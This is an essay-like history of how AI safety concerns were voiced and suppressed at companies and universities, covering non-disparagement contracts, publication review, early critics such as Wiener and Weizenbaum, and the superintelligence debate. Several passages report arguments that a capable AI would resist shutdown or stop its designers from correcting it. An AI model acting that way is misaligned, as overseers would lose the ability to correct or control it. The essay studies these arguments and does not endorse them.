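# How AI safety concerns were discussed inside AI labs and universities, and whose interests shaped the discussion

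## What counts as suppressing a safety concern, and who has an interest in it

Since at least 1960, people who build and study artificial intelligence have warned colleagues and employers about what it might do. The early warnings came mostly from university scientists. From the 2010s on, many came from company employees, particularly at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Broadly, a safety concern is any claim by a researcher or employee that an AI system or practice may cause serious harm, from biased output in a hiring program to the loss of human control over machines. Critics have often accused companies, and sometimes universities, of suppressing such concerns. The usual reply is that managers disagreed with the concern or that the person broke a rule, and the public facts are often consistent with both the accusation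 and the reply.

### Two groups with different fears

The concerns fall into two groups, mostly held by different people. AI ethics research studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and many alignment researchers worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the alignment side to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, to a 2016 list of technical problems called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The ethics side grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the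 social study of science and technology.

Alignment and ethics researchers come from very different intellectual traditions, so they interpret the same failure differently. If a hiring program turned down qualified women, an alignment researcher would tend to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, because they wanted good staff but trained it to imitate past hiring. An ethics researcher would ask why past hiring favored men, who decided to automate hiring, and who is now accountable to the women who were rejected.

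There is also some resentment. Ethics researchers often argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Their opponents complain that calls for justice or inclusivity give engineers nothing definite to build. The companies' critics have interests too, because money and attention are scarce and each group has a stake in whose fears the public believes.

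AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own camp, though about half of those who publish regularly have done at least some work in both. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences (2020 to 2025) and looked at who wrote with whom. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Counted from each side separately, the share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both lists.

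### How a company can shape what its researchers say

A company has an interest in what its researchers publish because a paper can affect its revenue and reputation, lead to lawsuits or regulation, and reveal secrets that a rival could use. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes firms that want to avoid a public backlash without endangering their business plans, and ethics staff who feel pressure to make principles fit their firm's sources of revenue.

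The most direct control is publication review, a company's approval process for papers its researchers want to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about social media companies, but the mechanism also applies to AI labs. Approval rules and confidentiality agreements let a firm withhold unwelcome findings or publish selectively. If a firm tries several remedies for hate speech and publishes only the one that worked, it has said nothing false, but its readers get a more favorable picture than its staff have. Review can also affect a paper's wording. In leaked documents quoted in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone".

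Some results go unpublished without anyone suppressing them, though. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives two other explanations, that the result might help a competitor or that nobody wanted to do the work of writing a paper.

Contracts reach further than review because they can bind people who have left. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement covers information, whether or not it is flattering. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover opinions based entirely on public facts. Such agreements usually don't cover illegal conduct, as Fortune (2023) explained in advice for laid-off workers, and an employee can ask the company to make the promise mutual. The exception for illegal conduct is of limited help in AI because much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

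Some companies put a promise not to criticise them into the employment contract. In October 2026 some British staff of Google DeepMind found that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law voids such a term to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure, which is a public-interest report about things like crimes or dangers to health and safety. One employee objected that even an unenforceable clause may frighten people. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the post-employment part for new hires.

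More often the employee makes the promise when leaving, and the company has to offer something in return, usually severance pay. Equity can put much more pressure on the employee. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares or share-like units, which they earn gradually, often over four years. Employees generally forfeit unvested equity, the part they haven't yet earned, when they leave or are dismissed, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They normally keep vested equity, the part they have already earned, even if they criticize the company. But if a contract lets the company cancel vested units, a departing researcher may have to choose between speaking freely and keeping most of what she owns. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so the company can apply similar pressure by controlling sales.

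Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' equity at risk if they criticized the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI then released most former staff from these terms and said it had never cancelled a vested unit. McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, called tying equity to non-disparagement highly unusual and said his company had never done it. Even without such a clause, an employee who holds shares loses money if her warning scares off investors.

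Managers also have a good deal of power that doesn't depend on a contract. They can give a safety team less computing time, move its members to product work, close the team, or dismiss someone. Managers also take these steps for ordinary business reasons, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why a manager took them.

### How a university can do it

Pressure on university researchers comes mostly through decisions about which projects win grants and which people win jobs, since a university seldom tells a professor what not to publish. Peer reviewers also reject papers, and hiring committees count the ones that were accepted. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, gives the example of a supervisor who talks a student out of an unorthodox project, and he thinks pressure on ideas at this early stage is perhaps the hardest kind to measure. In AI research, experiments on the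 largest models also need computing power that few universities can afford, so a critic of a company may depend on that company, or one like it, for the means to do the work.

Corporate capture is the claim that companies' money and staff steer a research field towards the companies' interests. This can happen even if every scientist is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a firm looks at a varied pool of researchers and funds those whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. The funding helps these researchers publish and win promotion, and those who are promoted go on to edit journals and review other people's work. Something like this happened in heart medicine, where drug makers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective.

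Dual affiliation (holding posts at both a university and a company) creates a conflict of interest, meaning that a researcher's money or position could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. Other fields handle such conflicts by disclosure, but machine learning researchers mostly did not disclose them between 2015 and 2019. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) examined more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences in those years and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three. They could not detect authors who held two posts but named only one. Not all their results support the capture thesis. Company papers showed at least as much attention to social impact as academic ones, though Hagendorff and Meding measured this only by counting terms.

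### Four outcomes

Once someone raises a safety concern, it can end in four ways. The people in charge may act on it, for example by delaying a launch or fixing the model. Someone may hear it but change nothing, because the deadline is close or because they have no power over the decision. The people in charge may weigh it and honestly disagree. Or they may suppress it by editing it out of a paper, using a contract to threaten the person who raised it, or punishing that person.

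Writers define suppression differently. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, uses the term for ethical oversight that exists on paper but has little influence on decisions. He says he does not mean intentional censorship. The causes he names include short development cycles and ethics teams that can only advise. If suppression means only intentional censorship, his cases don't qualify, because managers heard the concerns but didn't act on them. Such cases may do just as much damage, but the charge against the managers is less serious. The remedy is also different, because it involves giving review teams authority rather than protecting researchers whom a company has punished.

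Delborne's definition is closer to the narrow one. Scientists routinely resist unorthodox claims, and should, but he counts resistance as suppression when it silences or discredits someone in a way that breaks the accepted standards of science, whether or not the claim is true. His example is parapsychology, whose researchers faced double standards over publication and funding. One can accept that they were treated unfairly without accepting their claims. So proof that a company silenced a researcher would not show that she was right about the danger. A manager who disagreed with her may have done so in good faith, even if he was badly wrong.

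Some concerns are never raised because people who were not punished themselves saw others punished, which is called a chilling effect. Delborne cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty US health researchers after a political attack on federally funded work. Half had since removed controversial words from their proposals, and about a quarter had dropped controversial topics. The sample is small, and these researchers had been caught up in the attack themselves, so they were closer to its targets than ordinary bystanders are.

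### One returned paper

In an invented case, a researcher at a frontier lab sends the company's new chatbot 200 messages from imaginary users in a mental health crisis. She finds that it gives dangerous advice twice as often as the old one did, and writes a paper on the result. Two weeks later her manager returns the paper with the note "not ready for publication", which on its own fits three of the four outcomes.

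If the manager honestly disagrees, he will probably tell her why, for example that 200 messages are too few, or that the people who scored the answers knew which chatbot had written them. When she comes back with 2,000 messages, he reads the new version. The most helpful evidence would be a flattering paper that he had sent back for the same fault.

If her concern simply had no effect, the evidence is more mundane. Her finding stays in a tracking system, someone on the product team thanks her for it, and the chatbot launches on schedule. She is allowed to publish, but nobody makes time to approve the paper. Her job and pay stay the same.

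In a case of suppression, the communications department reviews her paper and asks her to cut the result rather than check it. In the same month, a paper that reported good news from a sample of 150 messages was approved. The stated reason for refusing her paper keeps changing, from sample size to confidential data to her "tone". A month after she objects, her performance rating drops.

These signs come from people who have judged real disputes. In *Has Squier been treated fairly?*, Martin (2020) discusses Waney Squier, a medical expert who faced disciplinary hearings after she challenged the orthodox view of shaken baby syndrome. He considers timing, which side holds the power, whether critics complained to the target or to her superiors, and whether they were willing to discuss the issue. But he most trusts evidence of a double standard, in which the target is treated worse than comparable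 people. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has its investigators look for several of the same signs when a whistleblower complains of retaliation. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to authorities or the public, or to managers through a protected channel. OSHA's manual also lists shifting explanations and open hostility, and has investigators ask whether the employer sincerely, even if mistakenly, believed that the employee had done something wrong.

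Motives can be mixed. The sample may really have been too small, and the manager may also have been glad of the excuse. US whistleblower statutes differ on such cases, so the same facts can count as retaliation under one statute and not under another. Some require that the employer would not have punished the employee without her report. Under others, the report need only have contributed in some way, and the employer then escapes liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

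### Which evidence deserves more trust

All of these sources can be misleading, but as a rule of thumb, internal documents and sworn testimony deserve the most weight, followed by accounts from named people, then anonymous accounts, then company statements.

People usually write internal documents before they know there will be a dispute, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But leakers choose which documents to release, witnesses in a lawsuit often have much to gain, and the worst conduct may never have been written down. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

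A named source risks her reputation, and colleagues can contradict her account. But she may be angry or now work for a rival, and she saw only what happened in her own part of the organization. Martin relied mainly on Squier's own account. He conceded that evidence of similar action against doctors on the other side could overturn his finding of a double standard.

Readers cannot check whether an anonymous source has a grudge, though the source may have a good reason for staying anonymous. The two Google employees who spoke to the Washington Post about the lifetime clause feared action from the company, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. The Post had also reviewed a contract, which provides most of the evidence for their account.

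Company statements rank last because the company holds the records that could settle the question and chooses what to release. They are often too vague to test. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said that they had mishandled sensitive information but identified neither the information nor the outside organisation that had allegedly received it, as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* noted. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These two statements are not enough to establish whether there was a leak or the company used the allegation as a pretext. An employer's vagueness does not prove wrongdoing, because privacy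 obligations or a looming lawsuit often keep a company from explaining a dismissal, even when the explanation would help it. When a company admits something awkward, as Google did in changing its clause, the admission is much stronger evidence than a denial.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. An employee who raised a concern and got a sensible answer has no reason to call a journalist, so the known cases lean heavily towards conflict. But completely successful suppression also stays out of public view, and nobody has a good count of either kind of case.

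## Early critics inside computing, 1960 to 2009

The first people in computing to warn about AI were mostly established scientists who published under their own names, and their opponents usually answered in print. This makes the arguments easy to follow, but it is harder to find out what employers and funders thought of them in private.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wrote that he had decided to give up secrecy and tell the public about the dangers of the new technology. He lectured on the subject to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*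 (1960).

Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always control it. His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each possible move using weighted factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Between games it reviewed its record and looked for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought it had escaped the programmer's complete control, even though the programmer had chosen all the factors.

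Wiener worried about machines that work too fast for people to understand what they are doing until they have finished, and that pursue the goal they were given rather than the one intended. Alignment research starts from much the same problem. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he realized that he should have stopped it. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, because there would never be enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

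Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from those by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

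Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wills of their own. Wiener invited that reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. But the bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do. The trouble comes from intermediate steps that the owner never examined, and Samuel acknowledged that a machine could derive such steps by rule. So Samuel could be right about how computers work without having answered Wiener's main worry.

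IBM also had commercial reasons to like Samuel's answer. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that stockholders had challenged IBM's president, T. J. Watson, over spending on game-playing programs. Sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a campaign presenting the computer as a "quick moron". *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a Taiwanese university, quotes McCorduck and cites Daniel Crevier's 1993 history for the claim that Watson had had enough. The article adds that IBM then suspended its AI projects.

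According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), IBM's interest in AI cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for it. But work on checkers and chess continued, so it is too strong to say that IBM suspended its AI work. The council's account relies mainly on published histories and interviews, and it gives no motive for the change.

The evidence for this motive comes largely from McCorduck. In her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalls that she first heard about the nervous customers from Samuel himself, who was in a position to know. But she tells the story about the elder Watson, who died in 1956, before IBM's chess program was working, so any complaint about that program must have gone to his son. Stottler Henke, an AI software firm, claims on a history page that IBM's stock rose 15 points overnight after the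 checkers program, but it cites no evidence.

Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck at a party in 1983 that the company had no bias against AI, although he admitted that it had until recently seen little potential in programs that reason with symbols. She eventually agreed that IBM took AI seriously. But she remembered full-page IBM advertisements from about 1981 that assured the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. IBM seems to have done AI research while playing it down to customers.

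That doesn't show that Samuel wrote what his employer wanted. While he was still at IBM, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which suited the company. But he held the same view long after he had moved to Stanford, when IBM could no longer reward him for it. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of blaming the computer for human failings. And if IBM did turn against intelligent machines to please its customers, Samuel's own research was among the work that suffered.

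Nobody seems to have tried to silence Wiener either. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that in 1949 a New York Times editor turned down two drafts of an essay he had asked Wiener to write. After the second draft, the editor wanted to combine the best parts of both, but Wiener declined because it would have taken too much coordination. In 1960 newspapers carried both his warnings and IBM's reassurances.

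### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to his doubts through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations with people. Its best-known version, Doctor, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. McCorduck watched Andrei Yershov, a visiting Soviet computer scientist, try a version of it at Stanford in 1965. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while embarrassed students looked on.

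McCorduck found this uncanny and fascinating. Weizenbaum found such reactions disturbing, particularly when psychiatrists suggested that programs like his might treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers can calculate but cannot exercise judgment, which he thought depends on having lived a human life. He concluded that a computer should not act as a judge or a therapist, even if engineers could build one that seemed to do the job. He also suspected that Pentagon-funded research on speech recognition would help governments listen in on telephone calls.

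John McCarthy, who had helped found the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". He called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He thought such vehement and vague moral condemnation invited abuse by authorities, who could use it to stop whatever research they disliked. He thought computer therapy would be moral if it cured people, but he doubted that computer science was capable of it.

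McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether it can be wrong to give a machine a job it does well. McCarthy thought the results settled the question. Weizenbaum thought a patient deserves to be understood by another person, so a program that made her feel better would still be deceiving her. Because the dispute was partly about ethics, no experiment could have resolved it.

McCarthy had an interest in the outcome because his laboratory depended on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the National Research Council, DARPA paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. Weizenbaum was therefore questioning the motives of McCarthy's main funder. But Weizenbaum had also benefited from the agency's money. He had built ELIZA on the computers of Project MAC, a DARPA project at MIT that spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. McCarthy could honestly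 say that the agency left him alone, since for the first ten to fifteen years leading researchers felt largely free of demands for immediate applications.

AI researchers also felt under attack, which may explain some of the hostility. McCorduck recalls that a committee reporting on computer science to the National Science Foundation planned to leave AI out, but the computer scientist Donald Knuth insisted on including it.

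Weizenbaum remained a professor at MIT until he retired in 1988, and he became a popular lecturer, but his standing among AI researchers was less secure. He was the university's best-known writer on computing and human values, yet according to McCorduck, MIT set up an institute on the subject and pointedly did not invite him to join.

McCorduck was a critic of Weizenbaum. In 1983 she and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plan to lead the world in AI. Weizenbaum attacked it in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that two AI pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had claimed in 1958 that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. When he said at a meeting in Austria in 1984 that the German military used computers, a young artist beside McCorduck muttered that it also used knives and forks. Her memoir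 describes him as a "cruel caricature of himself" who told audiences to give up computers altogether, which goes well beyond what he had argued in 1976.

She disliked him, so she had little reason to invent a slight that makes him look ill-treated. But she doesn't say who decided not to invite him, or why. His colleagues may have wanted to punish him for the book, or they may have found him hard to work with.

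Admiring AI could also hurt a person's career. In 1978 McCorduck's English department at the University of Pittsburgh gave her only lukewarm support for tenure, and some colleagues complained that *Machines Who Think* showed she had "sold out to the machines". The university postponed its decision until it could see how the book was received. This is her account, and she says that an earlier article of hers mocking the humanities had offended her colleagues. Still, her career suffered more visibly than Weizenbaum's did.

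### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

*The Fifth Generation* sold well and helped alarm Washington. Congress held hearings on whether Japan's project threatened national security, and some rival researchers said the book was meant to increase Feigenbaum's research budget. In the same year DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on AI and advanced computers. The planned military uses were a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

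Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) opposed Strategic Computing. The group began in 1981 as an email discussion about nuclear war among researchers at Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's laboratory in Palo Alto, and became a formal organization in 1983. In 1984 three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of the program.

DARPA argued that modern war moves too fast and produces too much information for commanders to cope without intelligent machines. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not foresee. They considered this a basic limit on reliability and concluded that such systems should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Wiener had worried about the same combination of speed and unforeseen behavior. DARPA did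 intend two of the three planned systems to advise people rather than replace them, but a pilot with a few seconds to act may have little choice but to follow the advice.

Objecting was easier at PARC than in a leading AI department. Xerox paid the salaries of the founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), while professors at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon relied on DARPA to fund their laboratories and graduate students. DARPA had also moved from open-ended research at a few universities towards applied military work, which made its money harder to accept for anyone who opposed that work. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, was still active in CPSR and wrote about how military funding affected universities. Nobody knows how many other academics agreed with him but stayed quiet because they worried about their grants.

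The critique did not stop Strategic Computing. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s, but mainly because budgets were tight and it was disappointed with the results. CPSR argued its case in public but had little influence on the decision. It also recognized earlier critics. In 1987 it created the Norbert Wiener Award for social responsibility in computing, which Weizenbaum received the following year.

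### The AAAI panel

Two decades later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, examined the fear of losing control of machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had proposed that an intelligent machine might design a better one, which would design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the related idea of a "singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people would transform the world. In The New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the AAAI's president, said computer scientists would sooner or later have to make a statement because so many people were talking about such things.

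In 2008 he set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 23 other members: Alan Mackworth, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Craig Boutilier, David McAllester, David Parkes, David Waltz, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland, Greg Cooper, Manuela Veloso, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, Sebastian Thrun, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Toru Ishida. They were leading AI researchers, and none of the well-known people warning about superintelligence was among them.

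The panel split into three groups. McAllester's group considered the pace of progress and the loss of human control. Tambe's group dealt with nearer-term problems, including privacy and the possibility that criminals would use AI to write better malware. Waltz's group covered legal and ethical questions, such as who should pay when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and what happens when machines appear to care about people. After months of emails and calls, nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference center where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

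The chairs saw limits to the comparison with the biologists, who in 1975 had just gained the power to alter genes and had paused some experiments. AI researchers were often disappointed by their field's slow progress. The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. But the panelists wanted more research on checking how complex systems might behave, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

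McAllester's group also recommended telling the public that the "radical outcomes" were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman gave hardly any such explanation apart from the remarks about slow progress. This is a weakness, because slow progress is a reason to expect the danger later but little evidence that people could control a very capable machine once they had built one.

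The field had an interest in calming the public. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage people before positions harden, as they had over genetically modified food. But the panelists also publicized several other dangers, and Mitchell, who had arrived very optimistic, said the meeting made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

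The panel's members also agreed less than the report suggested. McAllester later wrote in an email that many people had supported the wording about reassurance, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his very hardest to make one happen. Horvitz also admitted in an interview that he had mixed feelings. There is no sign that anyone suppressed McAllester's view, since he had chaired the group that dealt with the question, but the report summarized what the panel thought "overall", which left little room for his view.

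About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that the panel's members had felt no great urgency and had considered the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were by then also arguing for concern, but Selman's main explanation was that machines had finally begun to see and hear. In 2005, he said, the self-driving car Stanley had driven around "blind". Once neural networks could recognize images and speech, engineers could combine them with decades of existing work on planning and reasoning.

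The core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed far more data and computing power to work well, and many researchers had abandoned them. Selman conceded that the field had not predicted their success. That failure counts against the panel's confidence in 2009, which rested partly on its members' sense of how fast their field was moving.

Selman saw no agreement on what to do next. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technology behind them would be much harder because self-driving cars needed it too. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as mathematically proven limits on a system's behavior or a separate program to monitor it. He also noted that Google, Facebook and Baidu now had strong commercial interests in AI, on a scale new to the field.

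## Academic machine learning and the superintelligence debate, from 2014

In 2009, members of the AAAI panel could mostly keep their views on machines escaping human control within the profession. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and journalists began asking AI researchers whether their work might end in human extinction. Most of those who answered said no. A few thought it might, and some of them remember colleagues ridiculing them for it. Surveys have since found more worry among researchers than the public debate suggested, although how much more depends heavily on the question asked.

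### Bostrom, Russell and the first reactions

In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford, argued that what I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion might produce machines far more capable than any human. He also argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A very capable machine might therefore devote itself to something as pointless as making paper clips. Whatever its goal, it would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it could not pursue that goal once it was off. Bostrom concluded that researchers should work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one.

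Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave similar warnings at about the same time. He was harder to dismiss as an outsider because he had co-written the field's most popular textbook. He objected to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable enough machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Wiener's bottle factory illustrates the same problem, but the machine Russell describes can also predict its owner's attempts to stop it.

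David Krueger was then a master's student at the University of Montreal, a center of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that the press coverage of Bostrom annoyed nearly all AI researchers, who saw it as ignorant speculation. He suspects they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend their field in public.

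Part of the quarrel was over claims that Bostrom had not made. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who shared his concern said they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted research to begin early because they thought it would take decades, as managing climate change does. They feared that a machine would wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing something else, not that it would "wake up" and want to kill people.

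People then argued about who counted as an expert. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a former Microsoft employee pointed out that the best-known people worried about AI, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, were not AI researchers, and quoted people who were. The blogger Scott Alexander compiled a list of prestigious researchers who did take the risk seriously. He concluded that the two camps wanted almost the same thing: a few bright people should start on the preliminary work, and nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, found this encouraging.

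She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks and stood to gain if they looked uncontroversial. There was also less agreement than Alexander's summary suggests. In an email from the same period, Krueger told his research group that the field needed "a radical refocusing of research", which goes well beyond having a few bright people work on the problem.

### The sceptics' case and Russell's replies

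Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had both sat on the AAAI panel. In 2014 nobody could point to an obvious path from existing systems to anything like a human mind. Neural networks had become good at recognizing images, but the machine-written text that had so impressed Krueger two years earlier was, by his own account, rambling and largely incoherent. Engineers also can't do much to make a machine safe when they don't know what it will look like.

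Russell (2019) replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that when to start working on a solution depends on how long it will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because people were already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He compared this to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

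The asteroid comparison is a good answer to the claim that a distant danger can't matter yet, but it doesn't fully address the practical difficulty of preparing for one. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but in 2014 hardly anyone expected the leading AI systems of the 2020s to be chatbots trained on internet text, so some early safety work was likely to focus on the wrong kind of machine.

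Etzioni's main complaint was that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can answer hard questions without setting its own goals or acting independently. He also took the safety of programs that do act seriously, and in 1994 he and Daniel Weld had published a paper on how to stop software agents from doing harm. His distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only as long as nobody builds autonomous systems, and companies now sell AI agents because customers want software that acts for them.

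Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said there was "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless engineers built them in. Russell answered that a machine could protect itself without such an instinct because, as Bostrom also thought, almost any task would give it a reason to. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that engineers would build safeguards into a machine's objective and correct mistakes as they found them. Both men accepted that a badly chosen objective could be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether engineers would notice in time to fix it. Russell thought a machine smarter than its designers would already have taken steps to stop them from fixing it. LeCun expected people to learn from a long series of weaker machines first.

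Many researchers also had bad memories of hype and the funding cuts that followed, such as DARPA's in the late 1980s. As late as 2009, a professor ended a short lecture to Krueger and other students with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". LeCun had kept working on them while they were out of favor, and he often warned that AI had collapsed before because people promised too much. A warning about superintelligence can look like another inflated promise, since it implies that the field may soon succeed. Funders who believe it may withdraw their money again if the machines disappoint them, and voters who believe it may demand restrictions.

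Russell suspected that the resistance came from "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks. He was struck by a report from AI100, a long-term study of the field, which called superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no argument. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell had interests of his own, though a person's interests don't show that his argument is wrong. He directed a center at Berkeley devoted to keeping AI under human control, and his article came from a book he was publishing that month.

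Some sceptics thought talk of doom ignored more pressing matters. Etzioni complained that the pessimists forgot AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents, and Ng considered lost jobs a more urgent problem. Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not against electricity, and that the world had lost much of the benefit of nuclear power because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. His reply answers Etzioni's complaint better than Ng's, because someone can accept that extinction is possible and still think the next grant should go to a problem people already have.

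### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Etzioni published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review. He criticized Bostrom for relying on opinion surveys and presented his own survey of experts. Bostrom's figures came largely from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey he and Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013.

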